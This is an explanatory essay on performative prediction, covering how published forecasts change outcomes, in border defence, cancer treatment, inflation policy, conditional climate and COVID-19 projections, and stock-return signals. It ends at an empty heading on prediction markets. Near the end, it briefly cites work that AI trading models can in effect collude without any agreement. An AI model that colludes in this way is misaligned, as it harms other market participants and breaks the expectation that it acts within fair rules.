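Suppose a government reinforces its border only if the published forecast of an attack is 50% or more. The chance of attack is 10% with reinforcement and 90% without it, so no published forecast can match the chance it produces. In the drawing, the line runs near the top of the square, drops at the middle and continues near the bottom, so it never meets the diagonal. A forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast will publish 90%, 10%, 90%, 10% and so on.

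Only a downward jump causes this. If a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, a self-consistent forecast exists even if the line jumps. This follows from a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which Heitzig also uses.

Downward jumps are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that they arise whenever people act on a cutoff. Many American schools, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set figure. The paper cites a study of Wisconsin public schools in which students' chances of graduating jumped at the cutoff.

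If hundreds of local commanders each decide whether to reinforce, and their cutoffs are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, the jump becomes a slope from 90% down to 10% that crosses the diagonal at 50%. A forecaster who doesn't know the government's single cutoff, but thinks it equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, gets the same line. That forecaster can honestly publish 50%, although the true probability after publication will be either 90% or 10%.

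Economists also found limits to the 1954 result in their own models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied trade under uncertainty and concluded that a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. It is often easy to tell whether a particular forecast is an exception, because organisations tend to write their cutoffs into their procedures.

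### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced performative prediction in a paper of that name. A model makes a separate forecast for each person, and using it can change both people's outcomes and their characteristics. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score. The paper therefore replaces the response function with a distribution map, which gives the whole mix of applicants and outcomes that the bank would see after putting a given version of the model to use.

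Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, use it, collect new data and fit it again. The hospital forecaster did the same with a single number instead of a model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable model if the loss function (the measure of error) is well behaved and the data react weakly enough to the model. In the simplest case, with squared error, "weakly enough" means that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. The hospital's slope of 0.5 meets this condition, but its slope of 1.2 does not.

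Later work suggests that the limit is a real barrier. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves that once the sensitivity of the reaction reaches 1, no method can guarantee in general that a prediction range will contain the outcome a stated share of the time. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even slightly above the limit, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player gains by changing alone. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for finding one. These results are worst cases for models with many parameters. A forecaster with one probability to publish can still look for a stable value by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

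Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that updating a model after every new observation works best when reactions to the forecast are weak, but collecting more data between updates is quicker when reactions are strong.

A stable model can differ from the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error on the data it produces. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, since 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecaster who publishes 83% gets a slightly better score, about 0.183, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes heads more likely, so the coin is easier to predict.

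Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A company that steers its customers can report high accuracy without understanding them any better. Steering is also hard to detect from the company's own data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the data a model produced is enough to check whether it is stable, but proving it optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

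### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

If no single number is right, a forecaster can choose between numbers at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that randomised forecasts can always achieve a form of calibration, even if people's response jumps abruptly as the forecast changes. The forecaster does not need to know the response function. The proof uses algorithms that stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs one of these algorithms for many rounds, then makes each new forecast with a rule drawn at random from those used in past rounds. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it.

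One such algorithm is K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each number it might publish next, K29 adds up the past errors, giving more weight to forecasts close to that number. The total is positive if forecasts near that number have been too low and negative if they have been too high. K29 publishes a number at which the total is zero, or publishes 0 or 100% if there is no such number. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call the general idea forecast hedging, which means choosing each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve.

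In the border example, forecasts below one half have been too low and the rest too high, so K29's forecasts approach one half from both sides. Suppose it ends up publishing 0.49 half the time and 0.51 half the time. The average forecast is 0.5, and attacks come half the time, so the forecaster looks calibrated. After a forecast of 0.49, the chance of attack is 90%, and the expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.51² + 0.1 × 0.49², or about 0.26. The expected score after 0.51 is the same. Always publishing 0.5 would score 0.25.

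The calibration is also lenient. Attacks occur on 90% of the days with a forecast of 49%. Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, and such tests treat 49% and 51% as almost the same number. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) defends this leniency, arguing that the ordinary calibration score is too fussy because it treats days with a forecast of 29.99% separately from days with 30.01%. That is a fair argument for rain, but at the border the difference between 49% and 51% determines whether the government sends troops.

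The randomising forecaster in effect tosses a coin to decide whether the border gets reinforcements. An observer who saw the published number and knew the government's rule could forecast 90% or 10% and score 0.09. The information that would help the government is a pair of conditional forecasts, that an attack is 90% likely without reinforcements and 10% likely with them.

In Perdomo's example, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Mixing forecasts at and just above 50% is calibrated in the smooth sense, but it scores about 0.25, the worst possible here and no better than a forecaster with no information. A forecaster who published 0% would score 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer the outcome, but that follows only if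 accuracy is the goal. When the event is a war or a bankruptcy, the direction the forecaster steers it matters more than accuracy.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) obtains a similar result for models with many parameters. Its method reaches approximate stability under any reaction, provided the loss function is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues doesn't apply because the solution is a random mix of models instead of a single model.

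### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can be self-consistent and still leave people worse off. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

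A hypothetical example shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose the two groups are the same size and that, when the centre treated everyone, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survived six months. The centre now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%. Survival in the slow group stays at 60%, because radiotherapy made no difference to that group, but survival in the fast group falls to 20%.

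Doctors often judge such models by discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor was given a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died (ties count as half). Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks better because the patients it marked as poor prospects are now dying more often.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally under simple assumptions. If a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with good predictions, discrimination never falls. If doctors instead give a helpful treatment to high-risk patients who previously went without, discrimination falls because the model is working. A regulator who withdrew every model whose discrimination fell would withdraw some that saved lives.

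A calibration check does detect the change at the cancer centre, since the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed patients' outcomes, because the doctors either treat patients as before or have changed the treatment only where it has no effect.

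Models that lose calibration are usually retrained, but here retraining would make matters worse. A model fitted to the new data predicts 20% survival for the fast group, the centre still withholds treatment, and 20% survive, so the harmful forecast is now stable. If the cutoff were 30% instead of 50%, forecasts of 40% and 20% would both be self-consistent for the fast group, because the centre would treat the group if the forecast were 40% and withhold treatment if it were 20%. Both forecasts would be equally correct, but the 40% forecast would save twenty more patients in every hundred.

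Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### When the response changes or is uncertain

The methods so far assume that people react the same way each time. In the framework of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, using the same model at two times must produce the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of memory, since people respond to each model as if it were the first. But real people remember, and a bank whose depositors panicked last year may have arranged emergency credit since. A self-consistent forecast from last year's data can then be wrong this year, even if it was calculated correctly.

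Uncertainty about the response causes trouble even if the average response is fixed. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, study a forecaster, such as central bank staff, whose readers set policy. Suppose inflation will be 5% if the bank does nothing, and the target is 2%. The bank lowers inflation by some fraction of the gap between the forecast and the target. If that fraction is always one half, the forecast that holds is 4%, because the 2-point gap leads the bank to lower inflation by 1 point.

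Now suppose the bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to cut inflation by the whole gap. After a forecast of 4%, inflation will be either 5% or 3%, and the average squared error is 1. After a forecast of 3.8%, it will be either 5% or 3.2%, and the average squared error is 0.9. The lower forecast is biased, since inflation averages 4.1% after it, but it has the smaller average squared error. Moving the forecast towards the target shrinks the gap, so the bank's unpredictable reaction has less effect on inflation.

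Analysts usually treat such bias as a sign that forecasters are irrational, or that they mind errors in one direction more than in the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer their mechanism as a third explanation, citing the inflation forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's staff. From 1980 to 2019 these forecasts were biased for long periods, first in one direction and then in the other. Until the early 1990s, a forecast one point higher went with inflation about one point higher. By the mid-2000s the relationship had turned negative, and later it disappeared. The pattern fits the theory, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu do not claim to have ruled out other causes. The staff also start from an assumed path for interest rates, so it is unclear how much, if at all, they try to anticipate the policymakers' reaction.

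### Targets that study the forecaster

Readers may also work out how the forecaster arrived at a number and react to that, even without any ill will. In the simple inflation example, the forecast of 4% holds if the bank takes it at face value. If the bank knows the staff have already allowed for its reaction, it will work backwards to the 5% that inflation would reach without a policy change, and will act on the gap of 3 points. It then cuts inflation by 1.5 points, so 4% is too high and the forecast that holds is 3.5%. A self-consistent forecast still exists, but to find it the forecaster has to know how much the reader knows.

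Hostile readers are harder to allow for. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* considers an opponent who sees each forecast and makes the event happen only if the forecast is below 50%. This is the purest form of the border case, and the ordinary calibration error is at least 50 points whatever the forecaster does. A forecaster who keeps updating can still pass the smooth tests, since K29 and similar algorithms work against any opponent. A forecaster who stops updating and relies on old rules loses that protection once the opponent changes tactics. In either case, the forecasts don't help predict what the opponent will do. Game theorists analyse such contests using mixed strategies, in which each side randomises to stay unpredictable.

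Few real opponents have that much control. If an enemy's preparations, weather and supplies keep the chance of attack between 60% and 80% whatever its leaders decide after reading the forecast, a forecast of 70% is off by at most ten points.

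## Making forecasts conditional on the response

In the border example, no single published probability can be accurate, but the forecaster can publish two, a 90% chance of attack if the government does not send reinforcements and a 10% chance if it does. Each is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of an outcome given a stated action. Whichever action the government chooses, the forecast for that action remains accurate.

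### Why both numbers can be right

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an epidemic example of the same problem. Officials will order social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, which otherwise always comes. As at the border, any single number proves wrong. But the forecaster can publish a 100% chance of a surge without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The officials then choose distancing because it has the lower chance of a surge, no surge comes, and both forecasts are correct.

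The pair works because the forecast affects the surge only through the officials' decision. Once they have decided, a different published number would not change how many people fall ill. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. A target is no longer forecast-invariant if the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way, or if the action and the outcome share a cause.

They also prove that the condition is necessary if the forecaster knows only which things can affect which. If the forecast can then affect the outcome by some other route, nobody can guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. The proof constructs a reaction that makes every forecast wrong. In the epidemic, the public might stay at home if the forecast gives a surge a chance of 50% or more under at least one of the officials' choices. Staying at home prevents the surge whatever the officials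 do, and otherwise the surge comes. A forecast of 50% or more for one choice is then wrong about that choice, and a forecast of less than 50% for both is wrong about both.

If the public reacted less strongly, a correct pair of conditional forecasts might exist, but the forecaster would have to search for it with the methods used to find a single self-consistent forecast, and conditioning was meant to avoid that work.

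People's own caution also affects the outcome. The simulation study *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* found that neither government restrictions nor voluntary precautions would have controlled the waves of 2021 without the other, though it says its exact numbers should be treated with care. A forecaster can include this caution in the condition, for example "if restaurants close and people cut their contacts by a third". Each addition multiplies the number of combinations and makes the condition harder to check. Boeken and colleagues concede that their condition may be hard to justify in practice. They also mention forecasters in Germany and Poland who avoided the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead, before any new measure could have much effect.

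### Climate projections

Climate scientists have published conditional forecasts for decades. Emissions depend on politics, technology and economic growth, so modellers assume several emissions paths and project the temperature for each.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published since 1970 with temperatures up to 2017. Ten agreed with the observed warming, four projected too much and three too little. But in eight of the 17, the assumed forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences) differed clearly from the real one. The researchers therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which tests a model's physics even if its emissions path was wrong. By this measure, 14 of the 17 agreed with observations.

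The correction also revealed that some early forecasts were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s warmed too strongly for a given forcing because they ignored the time the oceans take to heat up. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, so it worked badly for a 1988 scenario in which forcing stopped growing after 2000.

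Readers often drop the "if" from a conditional forecast. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, describes how this happened to a scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. The scenario's designers meant it as a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without new climate policy, but many people presented it as "business as usual". In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) replaced it with a lower highest scenario, judging that such emissions had become implausible. *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026) reported that President Trump then announced that experts had admitted their projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He made a similar claim in December, according to *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* (Yandell, 2026).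 But the revision concerned how likely the emissions were, and did not refute the temperatures projected for them.

Part of the reason for the revision is that the world has begun to move away from fossil fuels. How much warming this has averted depends on where emissions would otherwise have gone, which nobody can observe. The new middle scenario ends the century 1.7°C cooler than the old worst case, but only about 0.7°C cooler than the average scenario without new policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster think the second comparison is much easier to justify.

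One remedy for such misreading is to attach a probability to each scenario. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, point out that averaging well-chosen scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, gives an ordinary forecast. When the target reacts to the forecast, though, the weights are what change, because publishing the average could affect which action the government takes.

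### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Epidemic projections can be checked sooner than climate projections. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine independent teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks ahead under four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined two levels of two factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant.

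No scenario came exactly true. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first checked whether the real value of each factor fell between the two levels the scenarios assumed. It did for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. They could not check the early assumptions about distancing and similar measures because they found no sufficiently detailed data on compliance. This gap matters because people may well change those behaviours after reading a projection.

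Next they selected the parts of the projections that fairly tested the models. They discarded every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant in the United States, which happened in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. For the remaining weeks they kept the scenario closest to the recorded vaccination rates and variant properties, or two scenarios if the data did not show which was closer. This left about 31% of the material. The table gives the results for the hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' projections.

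| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The ensemble was overconfident, but far less so than its members. It was much more accurate than assuming that numbers would stay level, but less accurate than the four-week forecasts, which for most of the period could use much more recent data. It did worst when hospitals most needed notice, correctly identifying only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising. It also missed the timing and size of the 2021 Delta wave, although the range of transmissibility in the scenarios had included that of the variant. Howerton and colleagues suggest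 several causes, including that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during the lull before the wave.

If the models were sound and the selected scenarios were the closest to events, projections for those scenarios should have been the most accurate, but they were in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, the models were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

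In an invented example, a model projects 900 hospital admissions if 50% of people get vaccinated. Only 40% do, and 900 people enter hospital, so the projection looks perfect. But with 50% vaccinated, there would have been only 700 admissions. The projection was 200 too high, and the lower vaccination rate hid the error.

Nobody can observe the 700, so an evaluator has to estimate it. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, tried three methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where they knew the right answer:

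- Judging only the scenario nearest to events, much as the hub's evaluation did, gave systematically biased results.
- Rerunning each model with the vaccination rate that occurred, and using the errors across all 50 places to estimate the error at the projected rates, recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 tests.
- Using outcomes in places with different vaccination rates to estimate what would have happened at the projected rates succeeded in 10 of 20 tests.

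They still prefer the last method in most cases, because it can use established techniques for estimating cause and effect and does not rely on modellers to rerun their models without hindsight. The simulation was an easy test because the models had roughly the right structure and vaccination varied at random. In reality, places with high vaccination rates also differ from others in age, income and caution.

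### Writing the questions

Runge and colleagues treat a set of scenarios like an experiment, with a purpose and a few factors that vary while the rest stay fixed. Combining their advice with Boeken and colleagues' condition gives a procedure that also works outside epidemiology.

1. Name the reader and the decision. A national vaccination recommendation is a choice for the health agency but an uncertainty for a hospital. The research organisation RAND likewise advises linking forecasts about AI to choices.
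2. List the actions the reader could take, including doing nothing, and add "any other action".
3. Define each action so that an outsider could tell whether it happened, such as "the defence ministry announces a call-up of at least 20,000 reservists by 1 March". A number on a scale is better than a label, because an evaluator can then handle cases that fall in between.
4. Fix one outcome, one deadline and one rule for settlement, the same for every action.
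5. Choose one or two uncertainties that could change which action is best, and forecast each combination. If the same action comes out best every time, the reader need not wait for more information.
6. Trace the ways in which the forecast could affect the outcome. If one of them bypasses the listed actions, add it to the condition or limit who sees the forecast.
7. Ask what would happen if the reader took the action for reasons unconnected with the outcome, such as a coin toss.
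8. Before the outcome is known, write down how to judge the forecasts if events match none of the conditions, and keep a copy of any model so that someone can rerun it.

The hub's teams took a median of about a month to design a round. A forecaster with two days can still complete the first four steps and use the coin-toss wording.

### When the action has a reason

The coin toss matters because governments usually act for reasons that also bear on the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. The invented figures below cover 400 tense periods at a border. In them, the government reinforces the border 90% of the time when its intelligence is alarming and 10% of the time when it is not.

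| Intelligence | Attacks when the government reinforced | Attacks when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 54 in 180 (30%) | 12 in 20 (60%) |
| Not alarming | 1 in 20 (5%) | 18 in 180 (10%) |
| All periods | 55 in 200 (27.5%) | 30 in 200 (15%) |

Reinforcing halves the risk in both rows, yet attacks follow reinforcement almost twice as often because the government mostly reinforces when an attack is already likely. A forecaster who publishes 27.5% with reinforcements and 15% without them will be perfectly calibrated but will wrongly suggest that reinforcing raises the risk. If the government therefore never reinforces, attacks will come in 35% of all periods, and the 15% forecast will be wrong because it changed which periods go without reinforcements. The government needs to know that the risk is 35% if it never reinforces and 17.5% if it always does.

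The pandemic in Germany had the same pattern, since the government imposed restrictions according to the state of the epidemic. Simply comparing weeks with and without restrictions could therefore make restrictions look harmful.

The pseudonymous blogger dynomight warns in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that prediction markets on an outcome given an action have the same problems as observational studies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* distinguishes observing an action from taking it. If an outcome has a 90% chance when you observe an action, you can't infer its chance when you take the action yourself.

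A forecaster who can see the intelligence can publish a separate pair of forecasts for each row of the table, which solves the problem if nothing else affects the decision. When the stakes are low, the reader can make a few decisions at random and measure their effect directly. Neither method is much help to an outsider forecasting a war.

### The branch nobody takes

Once the reader acts, the forecasts for the other actions can't be checked against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends every driver to the more predictable Route B. The forecaster then predicts Route B correctly, and the forecast for Route A is never tested.

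Even under the Brier score, a forecaster can have an incentive to misreport when the forecast affects the reader's choice. Suppose a reader must choose between two projects with true chances of success of 50% and 25%, and will pick the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sends the reader to the first project and has an expected score of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second sends the reader to the second and has an expected score of about 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The reader's chance of success has halved, but the record doesn't show this because only the 25% forecast is scored, and it is accurate. Special scoring rules can remove this incentive in some settings.

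Even an honest forecaster who predicts well for the actions readers take may predict poorly for the actions they don't take. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that a model with the wrong structure can predict the next few weeks well but be wrong about the effects of a new intervention.

A partial check is to give the model the policy that was adopted, hide the later outcomes and see whether it reproduces them. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) did this from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020. The model predicted the main turning points, but four weeks ahead it tended to overstate how far the policy had reduced hospital admissions. This error matters more than a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, because it distorts the difference between forecasts under different policies. According to *The need for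 methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, never tested its pandemic models this way.

### Opponents

In half of the hub's rounds, new variants appeared that were not on its lists, even though no one was trying to outwit the modellers. An opponent deliberately looks for an action that the list omits. A defender who asks for the chance of attack "if we reinforce the northern pass" and "if we do not" may get two good forecasts and then face a landing on the coast, which neither forecast covered.

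The hub coped better once it stopped naming each threat. In its last four rounds it allowed for hypothetical variants that evade immunity, and by the last round it grouped variants by how strongly they evaded it. Those scenarios stayed usable for the whole period. A military forecaster can likewise ask about "an armed attack anywhere on our territory" instead of a particular route. A broad question is harder for the attacker to evade, but it helps less in deciding where to put troops.

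Publishing a conditional forecast also gives the opponent information. If the forecast is a 90% chance of attack without reinforcements and a 10% chance with them, the enemy's generals can infer that the defender is relying on the reinforcements. They then have a reason to attack in the first two weeks if a call-up takes three. In that case the forecast affects the outcome other than through the defender's decision, so the condition of Boeken and colleagues fails and the 10% may be far too low.

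The forecaster can show the numbers only to the government, so the enemy can't react to them unless they leak. The enemy can still see the call-up, but a careful forecaster will already have allowed for that because it is part of the named action. The question should specify whether the government calls up its reserves openly or in secret, because the enemy may respond differently to each.

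## Forecasting in markets where others trade on the forecast

Unlike a government, which can use a forecast while keeping it from an enemy, a trader reveals something by using one, because buying a share raises its price. Other traders notice the move, or find the same evidence, and buy too. Much of the predicted rise then happens early, leaving little profit for anyone who buys later.

### How trading uses up a signal

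A signal is something observable today that predicts a return, such as a company's recent growth. Suppose a signal correctly predicts that a group of shares will gain 2% over the next month if nobody trades on it. Each $100 million that traders invest raises today's price and reduces the remaining gain by 0.25 percentage points. Buying and later selling the shares costs 0.5%, so traders keep investing until the remaining gain only covers that cost. This happens once they have invested $600 million (2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.5).

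The 2% forecast was conditional on nobody trading on it. People did trade on it, so the 0.5% gain does not show that the forecaster exaggerated fourfold.

A trader who alone knew of the signal would invest $300 million. That would leave a gain of 1.25%, or 0.75% after costs, for a profit of $2.25 million. Investing more would raise the price enough to reduce the total profit. Two rivals who each allowed for the other's trades would invest $200 million apiece, leaving a gain of 1% before costs and a profit of $1 million each. The gain shrinks further with each additional firm that finds the signal.

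But competition can't remove all predictability. If prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so people would stop doing it and prices would stop reflecting what it finds. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 1980, and *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026), a theory of how AI affects trading profits, builds on it. Suppose finding the signal costs each firm $900,000. Two firms can each earn that back, but with a third, each would earn only about $560,000 before research costs, so the third stays out. The predictable gain then settles at 1%, half a point above trading costs. Predictability should therefore last longest where research or trading is expensive.

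### What happens after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics of companies and their shares that 80 academic studies had linked to later returns. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst, then compared its returns over three periods.

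| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

After adjusting for differences between the predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns fell 26% once the original data ended and 58% after publication. Researchers who test many ideas and report the ones that worked will report some that worked by luck, and those won't keep working in later data. Some traders also read papers before journals publish them, so part of the 26% drop may come from their trading. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that luck and similar biases could explain, and attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading by people who had learned of the research.

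Other evidence fits this explanation. After publication, trading in the affected shares rose, and so did bets against the shares predicted to do poorly. Returns also fell less in portfolios of shares that are hard or risky to trade, which is consistent with the Grossman–Stiglitz argument.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory. They matched each of 200 published predictors with the ratios that passed a standard significance test over the years the predictor's original study covered. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the data-mined ratios kept 51%.

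The result is strong evidence that peer review added very little to a signal's durability, at least for papers published from 1973 to 2016. It also weakens the case that journals caused the decay, since signals with no paper behind them lost about as much. But it can't show that publication has no effect, because the strongest data-mined ratios concerned the same things as the published studies, such as investment, share issues and debt. A fund that reads about corporate investment and bets against fast-growing companies will also reduce the returns on dozens of data-mined ratios that pick out the same companies. Publication therefore affects the comparison group too, just as a published forecast about one firm can affect its competitors.

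The timing of the decline suggests that the market changed. The 20 kinds of ratio that had worked best from 1963 to 1980 kept their full strength on average from 1981 to 2004, then fell to about 40% of it. If luck had produced those returns, they would have dropped in 1981. By 2004 the internet was spreading information faster and more investors were learning from academic work, and these data can't separate the effects of those two changes.

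An investor can expect a signal's return to fall by about half from the published figure, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to someone deciding whether to keep a signal secret, because secrecy stops other traders from using the signal but doesn't help if the original return was luck. A research firm with many unpublished signals could estimate how much of the fall is due to publication by publishing a random half of them and comparing the two halves' later returns, provided it kept related signals in the same half.

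### Investors who use similar AI models

If ten firms use ten different signals of the kind described above, each can limit its trades to $300 million and leave a gain of 1.25%. If their models all find the same signal, and each firm takes the others' trades into account, together they will invest about $545 million in it and leave a gain of about 0.64%. Firms that train similar models on the same prices, news and company filings could therefore use up signals faster than firms whose analysts disagree.

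Meng and Chen turn this into a formula for a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its strength. They start from a half-life of about 58 months, based on McLean and Pontiff's results, and add a term that shortens it as more firms use AI and as their predictions become more similar. If 70% of firms use AI and the correlation between their signals is 0.6, the half-life falls to 18 months. A 2% gain would then shrink to 0.5% in three years instead of nearly ten.

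The 18-month figure is a theoretical result. Meng and Chen describe part of their paper as empirical validation, but that part consists of simulations calibrated to real sources. They report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, but those portfolios are simulated. The starting figure of 58 months is also subject to the dispute about how much of the decay McLean and Pontiff found came from trading. Meng and Chen point out that hedge funds have done worse during the years in which AI spread, but the ratios that Chen and colleagues studied had already weakened after 2004, well before today's models.

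Similar models might even make some signals last longer. Meng and Chen cite work by Winston Dou and colleagues (2025) showing that AI traders can in effect collude without any agreement, and they expect this to squeeze returns further. But if the ten firms' models learned to hold back like a cartel, the firms would together invest $300 million and leave 1.25%, as a single trader would. To measure which effect is stronger, researchers would need records of what firms' models predicted and what the firms then bought, and would have to compare signals that AI can easily find with signals it can't.

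### Policies and prices that anticipate each other

A statistical relationship can also break down when a government relies on it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models fitted to past data can't reliably forecast the effects of a new policy, because people's habits depend on the policy they are used to. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for decades, with ups and downs that nobody foresaw. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, so when prices rise unexpectedly fast, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point from its usual 5%. A statistician who fits a line to the record finds that 4% inflation goes with 4% unemployment, and forecasts that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%.

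The government likes the forecast and announces that it will aim for 6% inflation from now on. Unions and employers hear the announcement and agree on wages that rise four points faster than before. Inflation reaches 6%, but nobody is surprised, and unemployment stays at 5%.

The statistician's line fitted every year in the record, and a longer record of the same policy would not have revealed the problem. A useful conditional forecast would have given 3% unemployment for one year of unexpected 6% inflation, and 5% unemployment for an announced policy of 6% inflation. The condition has to specify both what the government will do and what people will know.

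Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward S. Prescott analysed a related problem in 2010, that of regulators who learn from market prices. Suppose a bank supervisor wants to rescue any bank whose shares would be worth less than $50 without help, and a rescue adds $20 to the value of a share. Traders know what each bank is worth, but the supervisor sees only the price. If traders expect a rescue, a weak bank whose shares are worth $40 without help trades at $60, the same price as a sound bank worth $60. A supervisor who takes $60 as a sign of health will do nothing, and the weak bank's shares will turn out to be worth $40. But if they trade at $40, the supervisor will step in and they will be worth $60. Either price is wrong, just as any single number would have been in the border forecast.

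Bond, Goldstein and Prescott concluded that the regulator's own information and the market's complement each other. In this example, an inspection accurate to within $9 could distinguish the $40 bank from the $60 bank, and the price would then give the exact value. The supervisor could also look at a second market, where people bet on whether a rescue will happen. A $60 share price means a sound bank if traders think a rescue very unlikely, and a weak one if they think it almost certain. But the supervisor's own staff would know whether a rescue was coming before anyone else and could profit by betting on it.

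### Pushing the price of a prediction market

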